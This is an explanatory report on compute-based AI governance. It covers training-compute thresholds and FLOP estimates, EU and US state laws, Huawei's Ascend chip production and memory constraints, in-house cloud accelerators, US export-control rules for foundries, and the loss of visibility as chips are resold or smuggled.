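# How compute-based oversight of AI loses visibility, and what reporting would have to cover

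## What compute-based oversight counts, and where

Compute governance is the oversight of artificial intelligence through the computing hardware that developers use to build and run it. "Compute" refers both to the machines and to the amount of arithmetic they perform, and a government can count either. It can record how many specialised chips a manufacturer ships and who buys them, how large a data centre is and who rents time in it, or how many operations a developer used to train a model. Most of the law so far concerns training. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a model's developer takes on legal duties. The United States had a federal threshold from October 2023 to January 2025.

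### Why regulators chose compute

The fullest early case for compute-based oversight is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), written by nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and a number of universities. The paper starts from the technical inputs to an AI model, which are data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are files that anyone with a copy can duplicate, so they are hard for a regulator to restrict. Chips are physical objects that have to be manufactured, shipped, housed and powered, and only one company can have a given chip at a time.

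The paper identifies four properties of compute that follow from that difference. Large-scale AI work is detectable because it takes thousands of chips in a building that uses a lot of electricity. Hardware is excludable because a seller can refuse a buyer. It is quantifiable because others can check the number of chips and operations. Its production is concentrated, with a handful of firms dominating the hardest steps, including chip design, fabrication and making the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The authors disagreed about which policies to build on these properties. The paper also lists risks of compute governance, including threats to privacy and the concentration of power. The weak points it names are better algorithms, dangerous narrow models that need little compute, and the incentive that any control gives people to evade it.

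Compute matters for oversight largely because it has a fairly regular relation to what a model can do. Scaling laws, empirical curves that link training compute to a model's error on data it has not seen, show that this error falls smoothly as compute rises. Performance on actual tasks improves less regularly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Early versions scored close to zero at addition, subtraction and multiplication, but performance jumped once training compute reached about 2×10^22 operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, though many uses require a fully correct answer.

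*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) proposes using training compute as a first filter for regulation. Crossing a threshold would trigger notification and closer examination, and the results of that examination would decide what precautions the developer must take. Training compute suits this role because it is easy to calculate, is available early, ideally before training starts, and can be checked by an outsider such as a cloud provider without revealing the developer's secrets. Capability tests and risk estimates track danger more closely, but they are much harder to carry out and mostly become available late. The paper replies in part to the researcher Sara Hooker, who had warned that thresholds might soon be obsolete. It grants that any fixed threshold would weaken as algorithmic efficiency improves and less compute is needed to reach a given capability, but suggests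 that the weakening might be gradual. Later tests can clear harmless models that cross the threshold, but they would not catch a dangerous model that stays below it, because nothing would trigger them.

### The units

One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model, while a chip's speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second. Even specialists confuse the two. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a careful comparison of AI laws from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the unit in the state thresholds as operations per second. Under that reading, a threshold of 10^26 would apply only to a machine with about 100 billion top-end chips.

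An accelerator is a chip built for AI arithmetic, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or a Huawei Ascend. A cluster is a group of accelerators working as one system. Clusters usually sit in one data centre, because the chips exchange data constantly and distance slows that exchange, though Sastry and colleagues allow for a cluster whose parts are far apart.

The Nvidia H100, the field's reference chip, reaches a peak of about 989 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. US export controls grade chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. The H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Its predecessor, the A100, peaks at 312 trillion and has a TPP of about 5,000. Multiplying by bit length keeps TPP about the same whichever number format the seller quotes, because an H100 runs about twice as fast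 on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

TPP describes one chip. For a stock of mixed chips, analysts use the H100-equivalent, which expresses the combined capacity as a number of H100s. An A100 counts as roughly a third of one. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, bases the measure on peak speed, so real output may differ. On that measure, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. How many were running is less certain. The estimate is 16 million if chips start operating one quarter after sale and 12 million if they take two quarters, which leaves four to eight million sold but not yet running.

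### Working out a training run

There are two common ways to estimate training compute, and both appear in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). One starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that make up the model, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments it trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token forward through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

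DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 37×10^9 × 14.8×10^12, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. The Commission offers this formula for dense models, in which every token uses every parameter, but each token in DeepSeek-V3 uses only a small part of the model's 671 billion parameters. Using the total in the formula would give 6×10^25 FLOP, about eighteen times too much, and would wrongly put the model above the European threshold.

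The other estimate starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the duration in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip, and U is the utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice. An H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 3.1×10^21 operations in 90 days. A run of 10^26 operations therefore needs about 32,500 H100s for 90 days. A run of 10^25 needs about 3,250, and a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's needs fewer than 1,100.

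Developers have some leeway in both calculations. The European Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error, so a provider could in good faith report 8×10^24 for a run that passed 10^25. It also tells providers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision, whereas TPP, the export-control measure, weights them by bit length. A cluster's TPP therefore does not convert directly into the operations that count towards the European threshold. Heim and Koessler thought the choice of method mattered little while the largest runs were growing fourfold each year, which is true for a model far above a threshold but less so for one near it.

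### Where someone can take a count

A reporting point is a place where a count is possible on the path from chip factory to deployed model. The table lists these points in order.

| Reporting point | Who holds the record | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Chip designers, foundries, packaging firms | How many accelerators of each type exist |
| Sale and resale | Sellers, server makers and export-licensing offices; after the first sale, often only the two parties | The first buyer and the declared destination |
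| Data centre | The operator and its electricity supplier | Power capacity, and the machines on site |
| Cloud customer | The cloud provider | Who pays, for how many chip-hours, on what hardware |
| Training run | The developer | Parameters, tokens, chips and duration, and so training compute |
| Deployed model | The developer or a hosting company; no single party once the weights are public | Release date, version and amount of use |

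Few companies hold records of chip production, and the numbers in those records are large and regular, but they don't show what anyone will do with the chips. Sales records add the buyer's name, but the buyer may not be the user. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia and other chip sellers may record a sale when the chips go to a server maker, before any cloud company receives them. Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls presuppose an ability to check who uses a chip, and for what, long after the sale. The controls do not provide that ability.

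Electricity is the most useful trace of compute at the data centre. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converted into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. An outsider can make a similar estimate from a power bill or from infrared images of waste heat. But they cannot tell AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling by electricity use alone, and according to Ansari nobody has published the rate of false alarms.

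Cloud records are more detailed, because providers already log chip-hours, hardware type, network layout and power draw to bill customers and detect fraud. These records matter more because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so the company that owns the chips is not the one developing the model. Ansari describes software that identifies AI training from such data with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. That result applies to customers who are not trying to disguise their work, and no one has systematically tested the software on customers who are. Each provider also sees only what its customers run on its own machines, not what they run in private data centres or on machines rented elsewhere.

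The thresholds apply at the developer, the only party that holds all the quantities in the two formulas. Ansari found that the EU and the US relied on figures the developers supplied, and that no jurisdiction had an independent technical means of checking them. The deployed model is the last place to count compute, and in some ways the hardest. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that the compute users consume over a popular model's life can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. But this compute builds up in small requests across many machines. Once a developer publishes the weights (the parameter values that make up the model), anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy.

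### The thresholds and their status in late 2026

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold, at 10^26 operations. Developers working on or planning a larger model had to notify the federal government, describe how they protected the weights and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its failures. The order also required reports on clusters with fast internal networking and a capacity above 10^20 operations per second, which is about 101,000 H100 chips at the 16-bit rate. A cluster a third of that size could complete a 10^26 run in 90 days while staying below the hardware threshold, so only the developer's own notice would have revealed the run. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

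The European Union's AI Act applies more broadly and has two lower thresholds, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Above 10^23 FLOP, a model that can generate language, images or video normally counts as a general-purpose model, and its provider must keep technical documentation that includes the computing resources used. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it, and must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models.

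These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the power to fine providers followed a year later. The EU amended the Act shortly before the fining power took effect. The technology lobby CCIA had complained to Euronews (2025) that the draft amendment failed to raise an "outdated compute threshold". The final text, in force since 27 July 2026, kept the general-purpose and systemic-risk duties on their original timetable, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. They concerned safety, security, copyright and summaries of training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

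American states have filled part of the federal gap, and they adopted the federal compute threshold. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 and again in amended form in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. A comparison by the law firm Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), shows that the two laws are now similar. Both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and both put the heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's first version also covered models distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained on its outputs, but the amendment removed that provision.

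Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026. The law uses the same 10^26 threshold but makes one large addition, a yearly audit by an independent outsider, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported at the end of November that Congress had passed nothing that overrides these laws. The leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing some new duties on developers and also uses a 10^26 threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

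In the two state laws that Cooley compares, a compute threshold determines who must report, but the compute figure is not part of the report. When developers release a model, they must publish a notice covering its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Cooley does not list a FLOP count among the notice's contents. A state regulator may therefore learn that a company considers its model to be above the threshold but not by how much, and may learn nothing about a model whose developer places it just below.

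### What has to hold for the counts to work

Counting chips at the factory depends on having few suppliers. While a small number of firms design and make nearly all advanced accelerators, their orders provide a nearly complete count of those chips. Ansari argues that this concentration makes hardware-level controls practicable for a shrinking period, which may be about as long as engineers need to develop them.

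Sales and cloud records are useful only if overseers know who owns and who uses each chip. Every resale, and every rental through an intermediary, adds another party between the name on the record and the person running the job.

Detection from outside assumes that serious training takes place in large clusters. The clusters are still large in absolute terms: a 90-day run at the American threshold needs 32,500 H100s, which are hard to hide. But such a run now takes a much smaller share of computing capacity. At the end of 2023, it would have used a third of OpenAI's capacity, which Epoch AI estimates at about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Two years later, it would have used less than 2% of OpenAI's capacity and about 0.2% of what was operating worldwide.

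Compute thresholds depend on a stable link between compute and capability. Bigger budgets push more models over a fixed threshold, whether or not they are dangerous, while better methods let capable models stay under it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that in October 2025 outside analysts thought only a few models had passed 10^26. DeepSeek's latest models had not, although US government tests indicated that they were far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable American ones. Legislators in Europe and California allowed for some drift. The European Commission must adjust the EU threshold when technology requires it, and from 2027 California's Department of Technology must report every year on whether the state's definition still fits.

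## Domestic and in-house accelerators

Governments learn how many accelerators exist mostly from transactions. The seller records revenue, and exporting the chip may require a licence that names the product, the quantity and the buyer. An accelerator designed, made and installed in one country, as Huawei's increasingly are, needs no export licence. When a cloud company has chips made for its own data centres, as Google and Amazon do, there may be no sale to record.

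### How transactions become a count

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued a rule that requires a fairly complete record of certain transactions. Exporters who use an exemption for American-owned buyers in five countries must file a monthly report. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the report covers the parties and their ultimate parent companies, the destination, any further users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Multiplying each quantity by the product's TPP, adding the results and dividing by the H100's TPP of 15,800 gives a running total in H100-equivalents.

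Analysts without access to such filings work from company accounts and executives' statements. These are good enough for Nvidia, whose chief executive put 2025 production at four to five million AI chips. Estimates for Huawei are much further apart. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a US Commerce Department figure of 200,000 Chinese AI chips for 2025, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000 from that company alone. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts Huawei's output at 805,000, about four times the Commerce Department's figure for all of China.

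### Huawei's chips and who makes them

Huawei, the telecoms-equipment company, is China's leading designer of accelerators. Its main product in 2025 was the Ascend 910C. The Ascend 950 followed in 2026, in two versions with the same computing silicon but different memory. Huawei optimised the 950PR for the first stage of answering a request, when the model reads the whole prompt and arithmetic speed matters most. The 950DT suits the second stage, when the model writes one token at a time and fetches its weights from memory at every step.

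The figures below come from Epoch AI's study of Huawei's production. The 910C's speed is worked back from the study's totals.

| Chip | Speed relative to an H100 | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Estimated output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | About 0.8 | 128 GB, high-bandwidth | 3.2 TB per second | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950PR | About 0.5 | 128 GB, probably a slower, cheaper type | 1.6 TB per second | 750,000 |
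| Ascend 950DT | About 0.5 | 96 or 144 GB, high-bandwidth | 4 TB per second | 320,000 |

Huawei's newer 950 chips are slower than its older 910C. The 910C has two dies (single pieces of silicon) of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 has two of about 400. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them because it now relies more on SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, whose process is less mature than that of TSMC in Taiwan. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so SMIC has to expose each layer several times with older ones. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

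Much of Huawei's accelerator output so far has relied on foreign-made parts. A teardown of the 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought the wafers through a shell company. The orders were therefore in TSMC's books, but under another customer's name. As SMIC takes over production, the orders move to a foundry whose books American and European regulators cannot inspect.

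### Memory sets the limit

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies placed beside the processor and joined to it by thousands of short connections. Without it, a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data. The United States announced controls on HBM exports to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Between those dates, Samsung shipped about seven million stacks to China, according to Patel and colleagues, who put China's total stock at 13 million.

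They also calculated that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity. Huawei could therefore get processors more easily than the memory to go with them. Because of that shortage, Epoch AI bases its 2026 estimate on how many chips each source of memory could support.

The old stockpile of 13 million 16 GB memory stacks held 208 million GB, of which Epoch AI assumes Huawei received 80%, or about 166 million. In late 2024 and 2025, Huawei produced about 300,000 older 910B chips with 64 GB each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 GB each. Allowing for a fifth of chips failing in packaging, this used about 122 million GB. The remaining 45 million GB would supply 350,000 more 910Cs, or 280,000 after the same packaging losses. Memory smuggled during 2025 spared enough of the stockpile for another 150,000, which brings the total to 430,000.

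The other sources of HBM are newer. Chinese memory makers, chiefly CXMT, supply enough for about 240,000 950DTs, and smuggled HBM is enough for another 80,000. The shortage doesn't affect the 750,000 950PRs because they probably use a type of memory that CXMT already makes in large quantities. The total is 1.5 million chips, which matches what the Wall Street Journal reported Huawei itself expects.

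The smuggling figure is the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI derived it from the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors, counting sales above the usual level as smuggled memory at $15 per GB, and calls the result highly speculative. However, smuggled memory directly accounts for only about a twentieth of the 2026 units.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei could not make a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Most of the difference from Epoch AI's estimate comes from the 950PR, which does not use HBM. The two studies nearly agree on the domestic HBM supply, which Patel and colleagues expected to be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. But this agreement is not independent confirmation, because Epoch AI took its figures for CXMT's capacity from SemiAnalysis, the firm that published the forecast by Patel and colleagues.

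By Epoch AI's measure, the 1.07 million 950s are equivalent to about 540,000 H100s and the 910Cs to about 340,000, for a total of 880,000. Nvidia's estimated 5.9 million chips for the year are equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, each with roughly a seventh of the capacity on average, so the total computing capacity it produces is under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. Its share of actual performance is probably lower still, because Huawei's software leaves more of the hardware idle.

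The comparison is between two companies rather than their countries. Epoch AI assumes Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese AI-chip production, which would make the national total about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Cambricon, Baidu, Alibaba and others would account for the rest.

A 4% share is small in a contest over who has the most compute, but crossing a compute threshold takes far less. Excluding the 950PR, whose slow memory makes it a poor training chip, the 2026 output is still about 500,000 H100-equivalents. If Ascend chips achieve 30% of their peak speed, a run of 10^26 operations needs about 43,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days. One year's production could then support eleven such runs at once, if the chips were used for nothing else. Even the lowest estimates of Huawei's output would be enough for a run of that size.

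Memory supply will probably limit Chinese accelerator production for some years. With Chinese HBM alone, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output that year. If Huawei also had ten times as much smuggled HBM as domestic HBM, that share would rise to 11%, though Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still fewer than Nvidia may produce in 2026.

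### Joining weak chips into large systems

Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks through a fast shared network. At 0.8 H100-equivalents per chip, it has the capacity of about 300 H100s. Nvidia's comparable unit is a rack of 72 GPUs. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives a TPP of about 2.6 million for a rack of 72 Nvidia B200s, which is equivalent to 164 H100s. Huawei's system has more nominal capacity, but it uses more than five times as many chips, and each has less than half the link speed of Nvidia's.

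Huawei plans to ship its next system, with 8,192 Ascend 950 chips, at the end of 2026. According to Epoch AI, a system that size cannot give every pair of chips a full-speed connection. Chips in the same rack exchange data quickly, but traffic to distant racks passes through shared links that can become congested, so performance depends on software that keeps related work close together. That is easier for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of their many sub-networks, because engineers can spread those sub-networks across the chips. Huawei has not published the network measurements that outsiders would need to judge how well the system handles this traffic.

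On paper, eight of these Huawei systems match the 32,500 H100s needed for a 90-day run at the American threshold. They would contain more than 65,000 chips, plus the switches and optical links between them. A developer using Huawei hardware therefore needs a larger building and more electricity than one using Nvidia's, which makes the site easier to spot from outside.

### Which models developers have trained on Chinese chips

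Running a finished model is much easier than training one. A provider can divide requests among many machines, and a failure on one of them affects only the requests it was handling. In a training run, thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks. News reports often don't distinguish between the two, and claims about "DeepSeek on Huawei" can refer to either.

DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia hardware. It then tried to train a successor, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but Epoch AI reports that they could not complete a training run and that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

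Accounts conflict over which chips DeepSeek used to train V4, which it released as a preview in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend processors to train the model. Huawei said only that its chips had done part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version, according to a Reuters report retold in The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. The same report said DeepSeek did not specify whether it had also used Nvidia chips. Quartz (2026) noted that nobody outside knew how the work was divided. eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026) said DeepSeek's technical report confirmed only that its method for spreading a model's sub-networks across chips worked on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. The best-supported conclusion is that Ascend chips did some of the training for V4-Flash. There is no good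 evidence that they did all of it, or that they trained the larger V4-Pro from scratch.

James (2026) reported in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* that, according to the Shenzhen government, a cluster of about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs had post-trained the model, adjusting all its parameters. This is a smaller achievement than training a model from scratch, because post-training starts from a working model.

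DeepSeek's V5 would be the real test. In early November 2026, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relayed a Chinese newspaper's report, based on industry sources, that DeepSeek planned to train the model on Ascend. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, put the training in 2027. Later in November, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times said the training was already under way, citing people familiar with the matter. DeepSeek did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. Both accounts could be right if early trial runs came before a main run in 2027, but that is a guess. DeepSeek and Huawei have prepared for the training, and Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026) describes programming tools that they built and tuned on a system of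 128 Ascend 950s.

Other developers have gone further with less prominent models. Huawei's engineers reported in 2025 that they had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a language model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 of the company's Ascend chips at 30% utilisation. Zhipu, a Beijing developer, said in January 2026 that it had trained its image generator GLM-Image entirely on Ascend hardware, though GLM-Image is far smaller than the model behind a leading chatbot. Alibaba designs its own accelerators, and The Information reported in September 2025 that it was using them to train smaller models. China's top developers still relied on Nvidia to train their flagship models, especially in the intensive early stage, according to the article in Hindustan Times.

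The evidence for running models on Chinese chips is much stronger. Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* reports that DeepSeek serves V4.1-Flash to large numbers of users on Ascend 950DTs. DeepSeek has published the software, so other engineers can check how it works.

### Accelerators that cloud companies build for themselves

Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips are missing from sales records for a different reason. Each company commissions its own design, has a foundry make it and installs most of the chips in its own data centres, where it uses them for its own models or rents them out. Customers pay for time on the chips, so the number of chips can't be worked out from rental income. Export rules don't help with chips that stay in America either, because, as National Law Review points out, a chip installed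 in a US data centre has not been exported.

The clearest public figures come from announcements about a single customer, Anthropic. In October 2025, Anthropic said it would use up to a million TPUs, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due to start operating in 2026. The same month, Amazon said it had a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips and that Anthropic would be using more than a million Trainium2 chips by the end of the year. A Trainium2 has about two-thirds of an H100's peak speed, and Google's Ironwood TPU has about 2.3 times. If all the TPUs were Ironwoods, the TPUs and Trainium2 chips together would equal around three million H100s, more than three times Huawei's estimated output for 2026. These figures are ceilings and plans, which the companies released to publicise the deals and were not required to report.

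Individual in-house systems are also large enough to matter. Google can connect 9,216 Ironwood chips into one system, according to Epoch AI. That system is equivalent to about 21,000 H100s, and two such systems could complete a run of 10^26 operations in less than 90 days.

Regulators can also learn about this training through state laws with a 10^26 threshold, which apply to Google and Anthropic, both American developers, whatever chips they use. Without the sales record, regulators lose a check on what the developer reports, but the developer's legal duties remain. For a model trained on Ascend chips in China, an American state or the European Union can impose duties only if the developer offers the model in its territory, and it has no independent chip count to compare with the developer's answer.

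No other country has a domestic accelerator programme close to China's in size. South Korea has two notable designers, Rebellions and FuriosaAI, but Samsung and TSMC make their chips, so the orders pass through the same few foundries as everyone else's.

### What outsiders can still see

China still imports much of the machinery it needs to make chips. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer two years after it had bought almost none. Foreign suppliers' accounts offer some evidence of such spending. Epoch AI found that China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of machines that bond one die onto another, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. But equipment sales are a poor guide to the number of accelerators. Huawei plans to use this kind of bonding first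 in its phone chips, and not in an Ascend accelerator until 2030. Chinese firms are also developing their own bonding machines, and sales of these will not appear in any foreign company's accounts.

SMIC publishes its total capacity, which Global Times gives as 1.12 million wafers a month at the end of September 2026, counted as eight-inch wafers. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC's advanced processes will handle 60,000 12-inch wafers a month in 2026. That is equivalent to about 135,000 eight-inch wafers, or 12% of the total, and much of it goes to phone chips. SMIC's accelerator production could therefore double while its published total stayed the same.

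Memory has been the most informative trace so far, as Epoch AI's calculation shows. The calculation worked because the memory was foreign, so analysts could estimate Samsung's shipments and follow its distributors' revenue. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign memory to run out in 2026. Once it has, and CXMT supplies most of the HBM, analysts will have to estimate production at a Chinese memory maker as well as at a Chinese foundry.

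Data centres are harder to conceal than production figures. Satellite images show their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, regardless of who made the chips inside. Huawei has installed many of its newest chips at a site in Horinger County, Inner Mongolia. According to Hindustan Times, Epoch AI estimated that the site has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the United States. An estimate like this gives the approximate capacity of one site, but not the number of smaller sites that exist.

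### The foundry and designer provisions of the US rule

A foundry outside China is the one place where both Chinese-designed chips and in-house American ones can be recorded before anyone installs them. American rules have tried to use foundries this way since January 2025. At the time, a foundry often had to rely on its customer's account of what a chip could do. BIS had told foundries to treat more than 50 billion transistors, combined with HBM, as a warning sign, but a customer could order dies just below that number and have another firm package them into a more powerful chip.

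The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reversed the burden of proof. It presumes that any logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a finer one, is a controlled data-centre chip that needs a licence for any destination. A foundry or packaging firm could overcome the presumption in three ways:

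- The designer was on a government list of approved companies, or was "authorised", which required headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries.
- The foundry packaged the chip itself, outside China, and attested that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- One of 24 approved packaging firms gave the same attestation.

For authorised designers, the foundry also had to send BIS a quarterly report with the designer's identity, the products and the quantity sold. The reports do not cover designers on the approved list, which includes Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. BIS therefore receives counts of chips from smaller and less familiar designers, but not of Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, which TSMC could count exactly.

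The rule of November 2026, which mainly concerns computing power rented across borders, also closes the two attestation routes to some designers. A designer can no longer use them if it is located, or its ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Russia or another listed country of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that either condition is enough to exclude a designer. These designers now need approved or authorised status. According to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, the change is meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up a company in Southeast Asia, splitting a design into parts below the transistor limit and having a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make them.

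A second provision requires a licence, whatever the destination, when a foundry or packager transfers a controlled chip whose designer is neither approved nor authorised. This affects some friendly countries, including Israel. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

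The provisions make it harder to place an order under a false name at TSMC or Samsung, which is how Huawei obtained its stock of dies. A designer that wants to use those foundries has to identify itself to BIS or apply for a licence, and both leave a record. SMIC files no reports, so the more the rule shuts Chinese designers out of foreign foundries, the larger the share of their chips that will be made outside the reporting system.

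### Substitution or constraint

Some argue that export controls speed up the growth of an independent Chinese industry. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that China should stay dependent on American technology. Chinese analysts interviewed by Global Times expect the latest restrictions to push companies towards domestic chips, especially for running existing models. One plausible mechanism is that developers who have to use Ascend chips find faults in Huawei's programming tools, and Huawei fixes them, which makes the tools easier for the next developer to use. DeepSeek's progress from the failed R2 run to serving a large public on Ascend fits that account.

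McGuire draws the opposite conclusion from the size of the gap. McGuire assumed Huawei would make two million chips in 2026, more than Epoch AI later estimated, and still found that its total computing output would be only about 4% of Nvidia's. McGuire also calculated that selling China three million Nvidia H200s that year would provide more capacity than China's own chip industry could make before 2028 or 2029. Shortages reported in Hindustan Times support this view. DeepSeek restricted its chatbot in November to free capacity for training, and engineers at three leading Chinese developers said a lack of compute had repeatedly slowed their research.

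The disagreement narrows when controls on chips are considered separately from controls on what is needed to make them. Restrictions on Nvidia's sales send customers to Huawei, but Huawei already falls far short of meeting demand, so more customers do not quickly lead to more chips. Restrictions on lithography machines and HBM hold its output down. The evidence for a binding constraint is therefore strong for the next few years. The case for substitution is stronger over a longer period, and for software, which benefits from extra users even while chips are scarce.

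Even at low volumes, replacing Nvidia chips with Ascend chips makes China's compute harder to count. When a Chinese company lawfully buys Nvidia chips, an American seller has a record of the sale, whereas the only record of an Ascend purchase is in China. Export controls can therefore limit how much compute China has while also reducing how much of it regulators outside China can see.

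## Resale, smuggling and the tracking of chips

When a manufacturer sells an accelerator, it knows who the buyer is. That knowledge soon goes out of date, because nobody has a general duty to report what happens next. The buyer can move the chip, lease it out, sell it or lose it to a creditor. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of all chips changed owner each year without any report to a government. The first buyers would still hold 73% of them after three years and 59% after five. The loss compounds at any rate above zero.

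### The lawful second-hand trade

Most changes of ownership are ordinary business. When a lease on servers ends, the customer returns them and the leasing firm sells them. A data centre with a fixed supply of electricity has good reason to replace A100s with newer chips that do more work per watt, while the old machines are still useful to a buyer with power to spare. When a cloud firm becomes insolvent, its lenders or liquidator sell the hardware. Brokers arrange such sales, and some briefly own the chips themselves.

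When one American company resells chips to another, both have an invoice, but there is no export record. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed that BIS require a notice whenever anyone exports or re-exports a controlled chip or transfers its ownership. BIS had no such requirement at the time, so it had no complete count of the used A100s and H100s being resold.

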